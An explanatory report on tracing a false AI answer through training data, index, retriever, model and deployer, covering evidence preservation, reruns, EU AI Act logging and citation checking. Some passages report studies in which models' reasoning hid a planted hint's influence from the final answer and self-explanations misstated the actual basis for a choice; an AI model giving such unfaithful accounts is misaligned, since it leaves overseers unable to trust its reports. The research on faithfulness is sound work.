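# Assigning blame for a false AI statement: data, retriever, model and deployer

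## How a false statement arises, and three meanings of blame

AI systems sometimes give false answers. Assigning blame for one means finding out which part of the system produced it and deciding which person or organisation is responsible for it. This is harder than tracing a printed error to its author, because most commercial assistants combine parts that different companies make and run. A search system fetches documents for the question, a language model writes an answer from those documents and from what it learned in training, and a company builds both into a product with its own instructions, layout and warnings. Engineers call this use of fetched documents retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

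A component is any part of such a system that someone can change separately. The main ones are the training data, the index (the collection of documents the system can search), the retriever (which picks documents from the index and passes them to the model), the model, and the product settings around them. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The deployer is the organisation that offers the system to users or uses it in its own business, and it may also be the developer. Legal texts use these words differently. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) reserve "deployer" for a firm that adapts a model to a particular use. They note that the EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the business that uses the system a "deployer".

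In a constructed example, a customer asks an insurer's assistant whether the policy covers damage from a burst pipe. The assistant answers that it does, but the 2026 policy excludes such damage. The index still holds the 2023 policy, which the 2026 policy replaced. The retriever ranks the 2023 page first, and the model ignores the page's date. The insurer runs the index and the retriever, and buys the model from a developer.

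Insurers already buy assistants of this general kind from outside vendors. In *When Your AI Calls The Insurer's AI, Who Owns The Mistake?*, Hinton (2026) interviewed the head of Liberate, a company whose AI agents answer calls, emails and texts for property and casualty insurers. Liberate says it handles more than 3.5 million voice transactions a month for over 70 carriers and brokers. According to Hinton, it is unsettled who pays when the AI gets coverage wrong.

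### From training to reading

A falsehood can be in the model before the customer types anything. The developer trains the model on a vast body of text, and the model retains facts as they stood when that text was written. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, asked twelve models about medical recommendations that official bodies had since reversed. All twelve scored at or near the maximum on reversals many years old. Accuracy fell on recent ones, to 61% for a small Qwen model and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, though the recent questions may also have been harder. The developer and whoever supplied the data control this stage. An insurer that buys the finished model can do little about it except choose another, and the training text may never have included the insurer's own policy wording.

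Indexing is normally the deployer's job. The deployer gathers its documents, splits them into passages and stores these in searchable form. Leaving a withdrawn document in the collection is the most obvious mistake, and the insurer is responsible for it. Splitting a document in the wrong place can also cause errors. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a system using a design common in industry and sorted its errors into sixteen types. In one example, the split came just after a sentence about a travel company's new online booking platform. The retrieved passage mentioned "this user-friendly platform" without describing it, and the system replied that the platform was not specified. If a split separated an exclusion from the clause it limits, the system could produce a false promise of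 cover even from an up-to-date policy.

The retriever then ranks passages by how close they are in meaning to the question, which doesn't indicate whether a passage is current. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days", where both versions score almost identically against the customer's question. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that an ordinary RAG system that had to answer gave the superseded value 15–40% of the time. Those tests used a small model and mostly software facts, so they show that the failure is common but don't give a rate for an insurer's product. The deployer, or a vendor acting for it, controls this stage and has remedies available. VersionRAG, a retriever that tracks document versions, reached 90% accuracy on a test of versioned documents, compared with 58%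 for plain RAG.

At the generation stage, the model receives the question, the passages and the deployer's instructions, and writes the answer. The answer can be false even when the passages contain the correct information. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) attributes 28.4% of cases in a medical dataset, and 42.3% in a general-knowledge one, to models overriding evidence that the retriever found. Missing evidence accounted for only 7.0% and 5.8%.

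The developer and the deployer share control over generation. When Ahmed and colleagues added an instruction to follow the retrieved document, the share of correct answers that an outdated document overturned rose from 37% to 75% in one model and from 30% to 66% in another. A deployer can easily add such an instruction, with the reasonable aim of basing answers on its own documents. The deployer also sets how readily the system declines to answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) treats that setting, more than any defect in the model's writing, as the main source of risk in the commercial products it covers.

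The deployer is also responsible for how answers are displayed. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that public-facing firms heavily influence how people interpret a model's output. A toolkit from the BBC/EBU study of news assistants lists several display failures, including invented links, sources that readers cannot easily reach, and an over-confident tone. Genuine links can also mislead. In the tests behind *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, two commercial products gave 64 and 70 wrong answers out of 3,000 each, leaving aside questions designed to have no answer in the documents. Retrieved evidence accompanied 98% of one product's wrong answers and all of the other's. An insurance assistant that linked its answer to the 2023 policy would look well sourced.

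At the last stage, the reader may mistake a general remark about water damage for a decision on a claim. The user has only limited control over this stage. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that nothing in the writing marks a date or figure that the document does not contain. Many people never open the document. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

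The evidence conflicts on which stage fails most often. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), drawing on more than 150 papers, puts 40.9% of failures at retrieval and 30.9% at generation, whereas *Facet-Level Tracing* attributes far more to generation than to retrieval. One set of figures pools failures across many systems and the other classifies results on two datasets, so an investigator can't rely on either to decide which stage to suspect first. Failures also combine. If the index lacks the relevant document and the system does not decline to answer, it invents an answer that neither fault would have produced alone. Leung and colleagues likewise found that several types of error often occur together, because early errors cause later ones.

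Knowledge, like control, is spread along the chain, and no party has all of it. Reed and colleagues note that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models. Deployers adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers.

### Four kinds of false output

Checking whether the source supports a false statement narrows the search for the fault. Here, a document supports a claim if it states or implies the claim, whether or not the document is true.

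Some false statements arise when an AI system accurately repeats a false source. In a European Broadcasting Union study of more than 3,000 answers about the news, some answers presented opinion or satire as fact, according to ASIS, the security professionals' association. Other sources are deliberately false. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, which built questions around false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the narratives. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, so how a company builds the product can matter even when the falsehood began with someone else.

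The insurer's answer is of another kind because it comes from a document that was once correct but is now outdated. Ahmed and colleagues studied this failure across 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, counting only cases where the model had answered correctly without any document. Even without an instruction to trust it, a single outdated document overturned about a third of the correct answers in two models. The models could use documents, since they followed up-to-date ones in 97–100% of trials, but they were bad at judging whether a document still applied. Greater knowledge gave little protection. When told to follow the document, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 medical answers that it had got right unaided.

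A date on the page is a weak safeguard. In a further experiment, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document fixed and changed only the stated date of the question, from before the document lapsed to after. The answers barely changed. But when the prompt spelled out when the document stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. The date on an insurance policy normally shows when it was issued or took effect, not whether the insurer has replaced it.

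A model can also produce a false statement by distorting a true source. In one example from Leung and colleagues, the documents showed that a company had cut its liabilities by $30 million. The model wrongly added two figures and reported $50 million. The documents were correct, and the example shows no fault in the search.

Finally, an AI system can invent a statement that has no source. When asked to summarise a hospital patient's past medical history, the same test system described Parkinson's disease and its symptoms. The patient had been generally healthy, and the retrieved text mentioned no such history.

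These kinds of error can overlap. Another question in the same collection asked which stock exchange a retailer traded on. The documents did not contain the answer, but irrelevant passages mentioned New York, and the model answered "The New York Stock Exchange". One could call that invention or distortion. Published error rates often combine different kinds of error. The EBU (2025) found major accuracy issues in 20% of answers, a figure that includes both invented details and outdated information, although a publisher would fix those in different ways. In the insurer's case, a document does support the assistant's statement, so a check that only compares the answer with its source will pass it.

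### Three questions inside "who is to blame?"

Hinton's article opens with an airline's automated email that contradicted the airline's own app about a rebooked flight. A representative declined responsibility, saying "AI sends those emails." That may accurately describe where the email came from, but it leaves open whether the airline ran its systems carelessly and whether it owes the passenger anything. Amrish Singh, Liberate's chief executive, replied that the AI was working on the airline's behalf and that the error was part of the airline's own professional risk. Singh sells AI agents to other companies, so he has some interest in the view that the company using an agent carries the risk.

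*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to separate the meanings of responsibility that such exchanges treat as one. The broadest is causal responsibility. A thing has it if it was *a* cause of the outcome, not necessarily the main one, so a machine or a document can have it. Asking which component caused the false statement is a question about causal responsibility.

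Blame for acting badly applies to people and institutions. It depends on the duties of their role, whether they could have acted otherwise, and whether they could reasonably have foreseen the result. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot be at fault in this sense because it cannot choose to act differently.

Which party must pay is a legal question. In common-law countries, the main claim is negligence. The injured person must show that the other side owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty.

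Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for liability. *What's my role?* (2024) qualifies this by noting that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the cause, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrong. Somebody must have caused the harm, but it need not be the party that pays. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) notes that strict and vicarious liability both apply regardless of moral responsibility, so the party that pays need not have behaved badly either.

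A case from Tasmania shows that what caused a false statement, whose conduct is open to criticism and who was harmed can be separate questions with different answers. A blog post on the Tasmania Tours website recommended the "Weldborough Hot Springs", which do not exist. Visitors came looking for them, and the owner of the local hotel told Ralphs (2026), in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, that she was taking about five phone calls a day. The immediate cause was a text generator that invented a place, but the conduct open to criticism was human. The tour company had outsourced its marketing to a contractor, whom the company's owner blamed, according to The Independent's *Tourists flock to fake hot springs created by AI*. The owner normally reviewed each post but was abroad when this one went up. The post harmed both the tourists, who made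 a wasted journey, and the company, which the AI Incident Database's *Tasmania Tours* page lists as the deployer and which suffered what it called "soul-destroying" damage to its reputation. Ralphs reports no lawsuit, so nobody had to decide who owed the tourists anything.

In the insurer's case, the index, the retriever and the model are all possible causes of the false statement. As for conduct, the insurer left a superseded policy where its assistant could find it. The developer sold a model that ignored a date, and whether that was a failing depends partly on what the developer knew and what it told the insurer. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish stopping an error from paying for it in AI supply chains generally. Here, the insurer can delete the 2023 policy immediately, whoever turns out to owe the customer money. The customer has a contract with the insurer but not with the developer,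 so the insurer may have to pay even if the model proves to be the main cause, and then try to recover the money from the developer under the contract between them.

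## Securing the evidence before the system changes

Deleting the 2023 policy would stop the insurer's error, but it would also destroy evidence. Anyone who tested the assistant the next day would be testing a different system. The insurer should therefore copy the system as it stood when it gave the false answer, then repair it.

### What to save, and who has it

To reconstruct an answer, an investigator needs the following items.

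| Item | Why it matters | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt and earlier conversation | An earlier remark can change what a question means or steer the answer | User and deployer |
| Output, including links | It fixes the words in dispute | User and deployer |
| Retrieved passages, with their ranks | They show what the model had to work from | Deployer or its search vendor |
| Index snapshot | It shows whether the right document was there to find | Deployer or its search vendor |
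| Model version | A later version may answer differently | Deployer knows which model it requested; developer knows which one ran |
| System instructions | They may tell the model to trust the documents or discourage it from declining | Deployer |
| Sampling settings | They govern how much answers vary by chance | Deployer, or developer for default settings |
| Warnings and layout | They affect what a reader could reasonably understand | User, from a screen capture; deployer |
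| Date and time, with time zone | They tie the other items together and fix which facts were current | User and deployer |

The exact prompt is harder to recover than it looks because the deployer's software adds other material to the customer's question. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) examined LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, where the full prompt appears in the live output and can differ from the saved chat history.

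This assembled text usually disappears when the request ends unless the deployer logs it. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) rank evidence by how quickly it decays, with the assembled text near the top, and advise collecting the shortest-lived evidence first. An index lasts longer, but it changes whenever staff add or remove documents. The model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the training data last longest.

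Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest to reach for the party first affected. An outsider sees only inputs, outputs and timing. The deployer can also reach its logs, instructions and index, but not the inside of a model it buys from someone else. The developer holds the weights and training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their scheme on a set of real investigations, but it fits the insurer's case well. The customer has a screenshot and the insurer can find the 2023 page and its rank, but neither can look inside the model to see why it ignored the date.

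Saved evidence is of little use if investigators can't connect the pieces. If an answer cites "document 14" and the insurer later rebuilds the index and gives that number to another page, the citation no longer shows which page the system used. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), on reconstructing events from the logs of AI agents, recommends keeping the original tool calls and results in order, with the identifiers that link each citation to its record. Investigators can also compute a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, to detect any later change to the file, but a hash can't show that the file was genuine to begin with. A customer's screenshot is much stronger evidence if the insurer's log contains the same conversation at the same minute.

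### Splitting the answer into claims

An answer can be partly true, so an investigator should judge each claim in it separately. Suppose the assistant wrote, "Yes, your policy covers damage from a burst pipe, up to $5,000, if you report it within 30 days." That sentence makes separate claims about whether the damage is covered, the limit and the deadline.

Each claim has to make sense alone, so it should name what words like "it" and "your policy" refer to. It must also keep its conditions. If the assistant promised cover only for burst-pipe damage reported within 30 days, "The policy covers damage from a burst pipe" is a stronger claim than the assistant made. Predictions such as "you should have no trouble claiming" belong on a separate list, since they can mislead a customer without being plainly false.

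Each claim also needs a date on which to judge whether it was true. Suppose the 2026 policy took effect on 1 January and the customer asked her question in March. If her pipe burst in February, the answer was false, but if it burst the previous November, the 2023 policy still applied and the answer was true for that loss. If the question isn't about a particular loss, the natural date is the day of the answer. The investigator should write the date beside the claim before looking up the facts, so that neither side can pick the date that suits it.

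### Rerunning the question

The same prompt can produce different answers even if nobody has changed the system. A model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random. One different word early on can change the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable piece, which removes most of this variation.

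Other differences come from changes to the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the model version, the state of the index and tools, the routing of requests between models, and unannounced updates by the developer. An assistant that searches the live web also depends on pages that neither company controls. News reports about a false answer can become search results. In a Munich case, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, also changed over time.

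A single rerun is therefore weak evidence, but many reruns give an estimate of the error rate. Suppose the insurer restores the saved index and settings, asks the customer's question in 200 fresh conversations, and gets the false claim about cover in 180 of them. The estimated rate is 180 ÷ 200 = 0.90, with a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 200), or about 0.021. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.04, so the rate probably lies between 0.86 and 0.94.

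That margin covers only chance variation between independent runs. If the temperature is zero and the assistant returns the same text 200 times, the insurer learns little more than it would from one run. Answers that depend on each other cause a similar problem. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three texts to three writers in each session. One wrong match forces another, so Lee tested the results against chance by session instead of by text. Lee also excluded six sessions because they contained duplicated responses. Similarly, three claims in one of the assistant's answers are not three independent runs.

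The rate also applies only to one wording and one configuration. It may differ for customers who ask about "a leak under the sink". The insurer should hold everything fixed to reconstruct one past answer, but it would have to vary the wording and spread the runs over several days to find out what the public sees.

The error rate is also evidence of whether the insurer could have foreseen the mistake. At a rate of 0.90, the error would almost certainly appear in the first few tests of that question. At 0.01, fifty tests would miss it about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6).

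The same arithmetic limits what the insurer can conclude if it fails to reproduce the false answer. If the restored system gives no false answer in 200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.015, because a system with that rate would produce a clean set about one time in twenty. The insurer could therefore say that the error is rare under the saved configuration, but not that the customer made the answer up. The saved configuration may also be incomplete, for example because it lacks an earlier turn of the conversation.

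For an outsider, reruns that don't reproduce the error are even weaker evidence, because the developer may have replaced the model since. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that links an output to the exact model, settings and index behind it. Without one, an outsider has to assume that the tested system is the one that gave the answer. A successful reproduction relies on the same assumption, but it does show that the current system can make the error.

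### The model's own explanation

An assistant's explanation of its own false answer may be plausible but wrong, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text. People who catch a false answer often ask for such an explanation, and the reply can read like a confession. The complaint in *Starbuck v. Google* includes alleged chatbot "admissions".

Lee's experiment comes close to this situation. Six models were asked to match three exam answers about happiness to their writers' ages, which were 17, 28 and 45. In 603 sessions, Lee revealed the true ages after the model had made its matches and asked what had led to them. One model named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. In the sessions that gave no context for the texts, the same model had the lowest accuracy of the six, 23%, where guessing would give 33%. It also had the highest average confidence, 88%. Its diagnosis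 may have been correct, but anyone who had just been told the right answers could have written the same thing. The study shows that a fluent diagnosis is no sign of reliable judgement, though with only three texts it can't show how common this is.

An investigator of a RAG system asks, more narrowly, whether the answer came from the document or from what the model learned in training. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) put this question to four models after each had answered a simple factual question with a one-sentence document in its context. Before asking, they edited the model's cache, which stores the results of processing the earlier text. Swapping or removing the document's part of the cache never changed the source the model reported. They then replaced the part for the question and answer with the same part from a run that had used a different document.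 The reported source matched the run that supplied the replacement every time, although the visible words were identical.

So when these models said where an answer came from, they drew on something left over from producing it rather than rereading the document. That is mildly encouraging, because it gives a source report some connection to the original process. But Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the unedited model had given the expected answer and the expected report, so their results don't measure how often such reports are right. And a customer who opens a new chat a week later is questioning a system that no longer has what was left over from producing the answer.

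Delay and correction may make a model's account of its sources less reliable. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models identified where an item had come from almost perfectly in single trials. After a delay, the pattern of their accuracy reversed, and after corrective feedback, their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. A user who returns later and begins with "you were wrong" creates both conditions.

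Some models write out reasoning before they answer, and that text is worth saving too. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) planted misleading hints in questions and examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did. An investigator who saw only the final answers would therefore have missed the influence in about two-thirds of cases. Reading the reasoning would have revealed it in most of those, but not all.

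*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of self-explanations. In the study, 18 models made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. Other models then predicted the first model's judgement on a slightly different case, once without the explanation and once with it. The explanations removed 11–37% of the prediction errors. For example, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 84% would remove 20% of the errors. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model, even a stronger one.

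Yet 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the new case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die, and its explanation was that it would not take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to act and kill the men. A larger model may not solve this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness rose strongly with model size (correlation 0.87), but Mayne and colleagues saw no clear trend among commercial models.

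Experiments from 2025 also gave mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by Song and colleagues, in which models' statements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a concept directly into a model's internal state, and the model named it in at least some trials.

A model's explanation of its error can also be true without being evidence of the cause. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it was trained to say so. An insurance assistant that replied "I may have relied on outdated information" would be right in this case, but it might say the same after many other errors.

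An assistant's explanation of its own answer is useful as a lead. If the assistant says that it used the 2023 policy, the insurer can look for that page in the retrieval log, which is the evidence. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* recommends labelling AI-written accounts as such, so that no one later mistakes them for original records.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act does not yet require the insurer to keep logs. Its logging duties apply only to systems classed as high-risk, and an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards,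 but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The current text of the EU AI Act's *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This duty falls mainly on the provider. Under *Article 26* (European Commission), deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires. A company can be both provider and deployer, because the Act's definition of a provider also includes anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name.

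Even when these duties apply, they may not preserve what an investigator needs. Article 12 requires logs for purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. It does not mention retrieved passages or their ranks. Six months may also be too short for insurance, since a customer might not discover that she has no cover until a pipe bursts a year later.

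The insurer's assistant would probably fall outside the duties. The only insurance uses listed in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, and this assistant answers questions about burst pipes. The amending regulation lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, order companies to retain data, but mainly for systems whose provider also developed the model and for those built into very large platforms or search engines. The power is meant for checking compliance with the Act, not for helping a customer with a claim. Courts can order disclosure under product liability law, but the insurer cannot disclose a log it has already deleted. A customer who suspects a false answer should therefore ask the insurer in writing, as early as possible, to preserve the records.

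## Checking the statement against the documents retrieved and cited

Once the insurer has split the answer into claims and saved the retrieved passages, the investigator reads the passage cited for each claim as it stood when the assistant answered. The investigator then decides whether the passage supports the claim and, separately, whether the passage was true on the date written beside the claim. It helps to decide whether the passage supports the claim before looking up the facts, because knowing that the claim is false could bias the reading.

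Some citations lead to pages that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate failure from citing a real page that doesn't support the claim. Software can detect a dead link, but checking whether a real page supports the claim requires reading it. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical research questions, checked 4,649 citations to real records. It found that 37.4% fully supported the claim beside them, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. When a passage supports only part of a claim, the investigator should split the claim again, because the unsupported part may be the false one.

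| Does the passage support the claim? | Was the passage true on the relevant date? | What happened | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The claim is true, or the investigator split or dated it wrongly | Product settings, if the wording or layout misled the customer |
| Yes | No | The system repeated a false or outdated document | Index, then the retriever if the index also held a correct document |
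| No | Yes | The model distorted the passage, cited the wrong one or invented the claim | Model, unless the passage it needed never reached it |
| No | No | The passage is wrong, but not in the way the claim is | Model, though the index needs correcting too |

The insurer's false answer belongs in the second row. The 2023 policy promises cover for burst pipes, but it no longer applied to this customer. The investigator should next look for the 2026 policy in the index. If it is missing, whoever maintains the index made a mistake. If it is there but ranked too low to reach the model, the retriever is the likely cause. If both versions reached the model, the model relied on the wrong one, and the insurer should examine both the model and the index.

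Before calling a claim invented, the investigator should also read the retrieved passages that the assistant did not cite. The model may have taken the claim from one of them and attached the wrong link. This citation error may be unrelated to why the claim is false.

### Four scores

Engineers summarise these comparisons as scores. Suppose the assistant's full answer made five claims: that the policy covers burst pipes, that the limit is $5,000, that the customer must report the damage within 30 days, that she should photograph it, and that the insurer will pay within ten days. The 2023 policy supports the first three, and the assistant cites it for each. The assistant also cites an FAQ page for the cover, the limit and the photographs, but that page supports none of them. The retriever also found a claims guide that recommends photographs, but the assistant did not cite it. The payment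 claim has no citation and no support anywhere.

A correct answer would have needed three facts: the exclusion in the 2026 policy, an optional extra that restores the cover, and the advice about photographs. The retrieved passages contained only the last.

| Score | What it measures | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | Share of citations that support their claim | 3 of 6 = 0.50 |
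| Citation recall | Share of claims needing a source that have a supporting citation | 3 of 5 = 0.60 |
| Faithfulness | Share of claims that the retrieved passages support, cited or not | 4 of 5 = 0.80 |
| Context recall | Share of the facts needed for a correct answer that the retrieved passages contain | 1 of 3 = 0.33 |

Citation precision, citation recall and faithfulness do not measure whether a claim is true. The claims about the cover, the limit and the deadline are all false, yet they raise all three scores. Only context recall reflects the missing exclusion, and calculating it requires already knowing what information a correct answer needs.

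Unhelpful citations can also inflate a score. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character in *The Choice* was in a coma. The model cited three documents for the book's title, which the user had already supplied, but none for the answer, three months.

Scoring tools define faithfulness differently. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a system that received no documents scored 0.978 for faithfulness, higher than any version that received them. The tool lowered the score only for claims that contradicted the documents, and this system had no documents to contradict. Under the definition in the table, it would have scored zero. An insurer that receives a faithfulness score from a vendor should ask which definition the vendor used.

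### How automatic checkers work and how often they err

Most automatic checkers are either entailment models or language-model judges. An entailment model is a classifier that estimates whether a passage implies a claim, contradicts it or does neither. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives the passage, the claim and instructions for choosing a label, often with worked examples.

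According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), some commercial checkers give one score for a whole answer, while others highlight doubtful phrases without showing the relevant evidence. An investigator needs a checker that links each claim to a passage, since a single score doesn't show which claim failed.

Measuring how close the answer is in meaning to the passage is a poor substitute for checking whether the passage supports it. For example, a promise of insurance cover and an exclusion can use almost the same words. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports one test in which the similarity method wrongly flagged every sound answer, while a language-model judge wrongly flagged 7%.

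Models used as judges also make many mistakes. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, averaged 77.6% balanced accuracy on eleven collections of claims that people had labelled, with scores from 60.2% to 90.0% on individual collections. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that the judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so a judge that accepted everything would score 50%.

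Artificial errors are much easier to catch than real ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five checkers using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a checker misses errors or raises false alarms. All five scored above 0.8 on a set of artificial errors, and one reached 0.996. None reached 0.7 on errors that occurred naturally in RAG systems. Scores also fell by 0.09–0.23 on documents longer than 5,000 characters, a length that many insurance policies exceed.

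*The Deterministic Horizon* tested RAGAS, a widely used scoring tool, on 400 answers that experts had confirmed as unfaithful to their documents. With a pass mark of 0.7, RAGAS flagged only 36.8% of them. In 38% of the misses, the largest group, the model had overridden the documents with what it learned in training. Judges can also disagree. In *OpenBioRQ*, one judge put the share of wrong-paper citations at 15.9% and another at 10.6%.

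Error rates like these produce many false alarms when most claims are supported. Suppose that 110 of an assistant's 1,000 claims lack support, and that a checker catches 78% of those but wrongly flags 22% of the rest. It will flag about 86 unsupported claims and 196 supported ones, so roughly 70% of its flags will be wrong. Such a checker can still help compare two versions of a product or choose answers for review. But in a dispute over one answer with five claims, a person should read the passages.

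### How often answer engines cite pages that don't support them

*German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026), a June 2026 Engadget article about a Munich ruling, mentions a recent study which found that Google's AI Overviews regularly contained incorrect information and facts that the cited sources did not support. That description matches an analysis by Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models. Oumi did the analysis at the request of The New York Times and later described its method on its blog. *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, on beSpacific, excerpts the Times article.

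Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of difficult factual questions. GPT-5 judged whether each AI Overview answered correctly, and Oumi's own checker judged whether the cited text supported each claim. According to Search Engine Land, accuracy rose from 85% in October to 91% in February, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56% over the same period. In the February round, 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported, and the cited text supported 67% of individual claims.

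Google disputed the study. A spokesperson told The Deep View (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026) that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, on a benchmark full of errors that doesn't reflect real searches. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on a version of the benchmark that Google had corrected. This addresses the errors but not whether the benchmark reflects real searches. Oumi also checked its judges by hand, but only on a small sample. On 25 accurate overviews, its support checker made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negative ones.

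A more serious limit, which Oumi acknowledges, is that nobody outside Google knows what text the model received. Oumi compared each claim only with the page fragments that the overview linked to, so some claims it counted as unsupported may have had support elsewhere on the same page.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked claims against the full text of the cited pages instead. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches and collected 7,583 overviews. Of the 98,020 claims checked, 11.0% lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other on 1.4%. One overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, although its source explained that the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Human reviewers agreed with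 the checker on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, and both of the checker's mistakes favored Google.

Even 11% may be too high, because Xu and colleagues did not collect text from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every affected claim, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather pages also changed before the researchers copied them, so forecasts that were accurate when Google displayed them counted as errors. An insurer that checks an old answer against today's version of a page can make the same mistake.

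The two studies found that 33% and 11% of claims were unsupported. They used different questions and different checkers, and a checker that reads whole pages instead of fragments would find more support. Their results per answer are close, though, with Xu and colleagues finding full support for 41.9% of overviews and Oumi for 44% of correct ones. An overview contains about a dozen claims, so even a modest rate of unsupported claims leaves most overviews with at least one.

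More credible sources might not support the claims much better. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.045) between the credibility of the cited sites and how well they supported the claims.

Results for other products vary. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited public search engines and research agents that write answers with AI, and found that the sources these systems listed did not support large fractions of their statements.

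### A triage rule for search and model failures

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a rule for diagnosing a false answer from two of the scores, context recall and faithfulness. In their example, also about an insurer, the assistant wrongly tells a claims officer that a policy covers damage from a burst water heater. If context recall is low, they call it a retrieval failure, whatever the faithfulness score. If context recall is adequate but faithfulness is low, they call it a generation failure. If both are adequate, the reference answer or the judge is presumably wrong, and a person should look at the case.

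The distinction is useful because different people fix the two failures. Fixing a retrieval failure means changing the documents, how the system splits them or the ranking, while fixing a generation failure means changing the model or its instructions. In the five-claim example, context recall was 0.33, so under the rule the case would go to the people who run the search, even though faithfulness was 0.80.

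Darapaneni and colleagues tested the rule on 600 simulated wrong answers, each with a planted cause. It assigned 306 to retrieval and 260 to generation, left 34 undetermined, and matched the planted cause in 91% of cases.

That figure may overstate how well the rule works. Planting a cause ensures that a correct diagnosis exists, whereas real failures often have several causes. Darapaneni and colleagues also acknowledge that in real use a judge model produces the scores, so its errors affect them, and judges do much worse on natural errors than on artificial ones.

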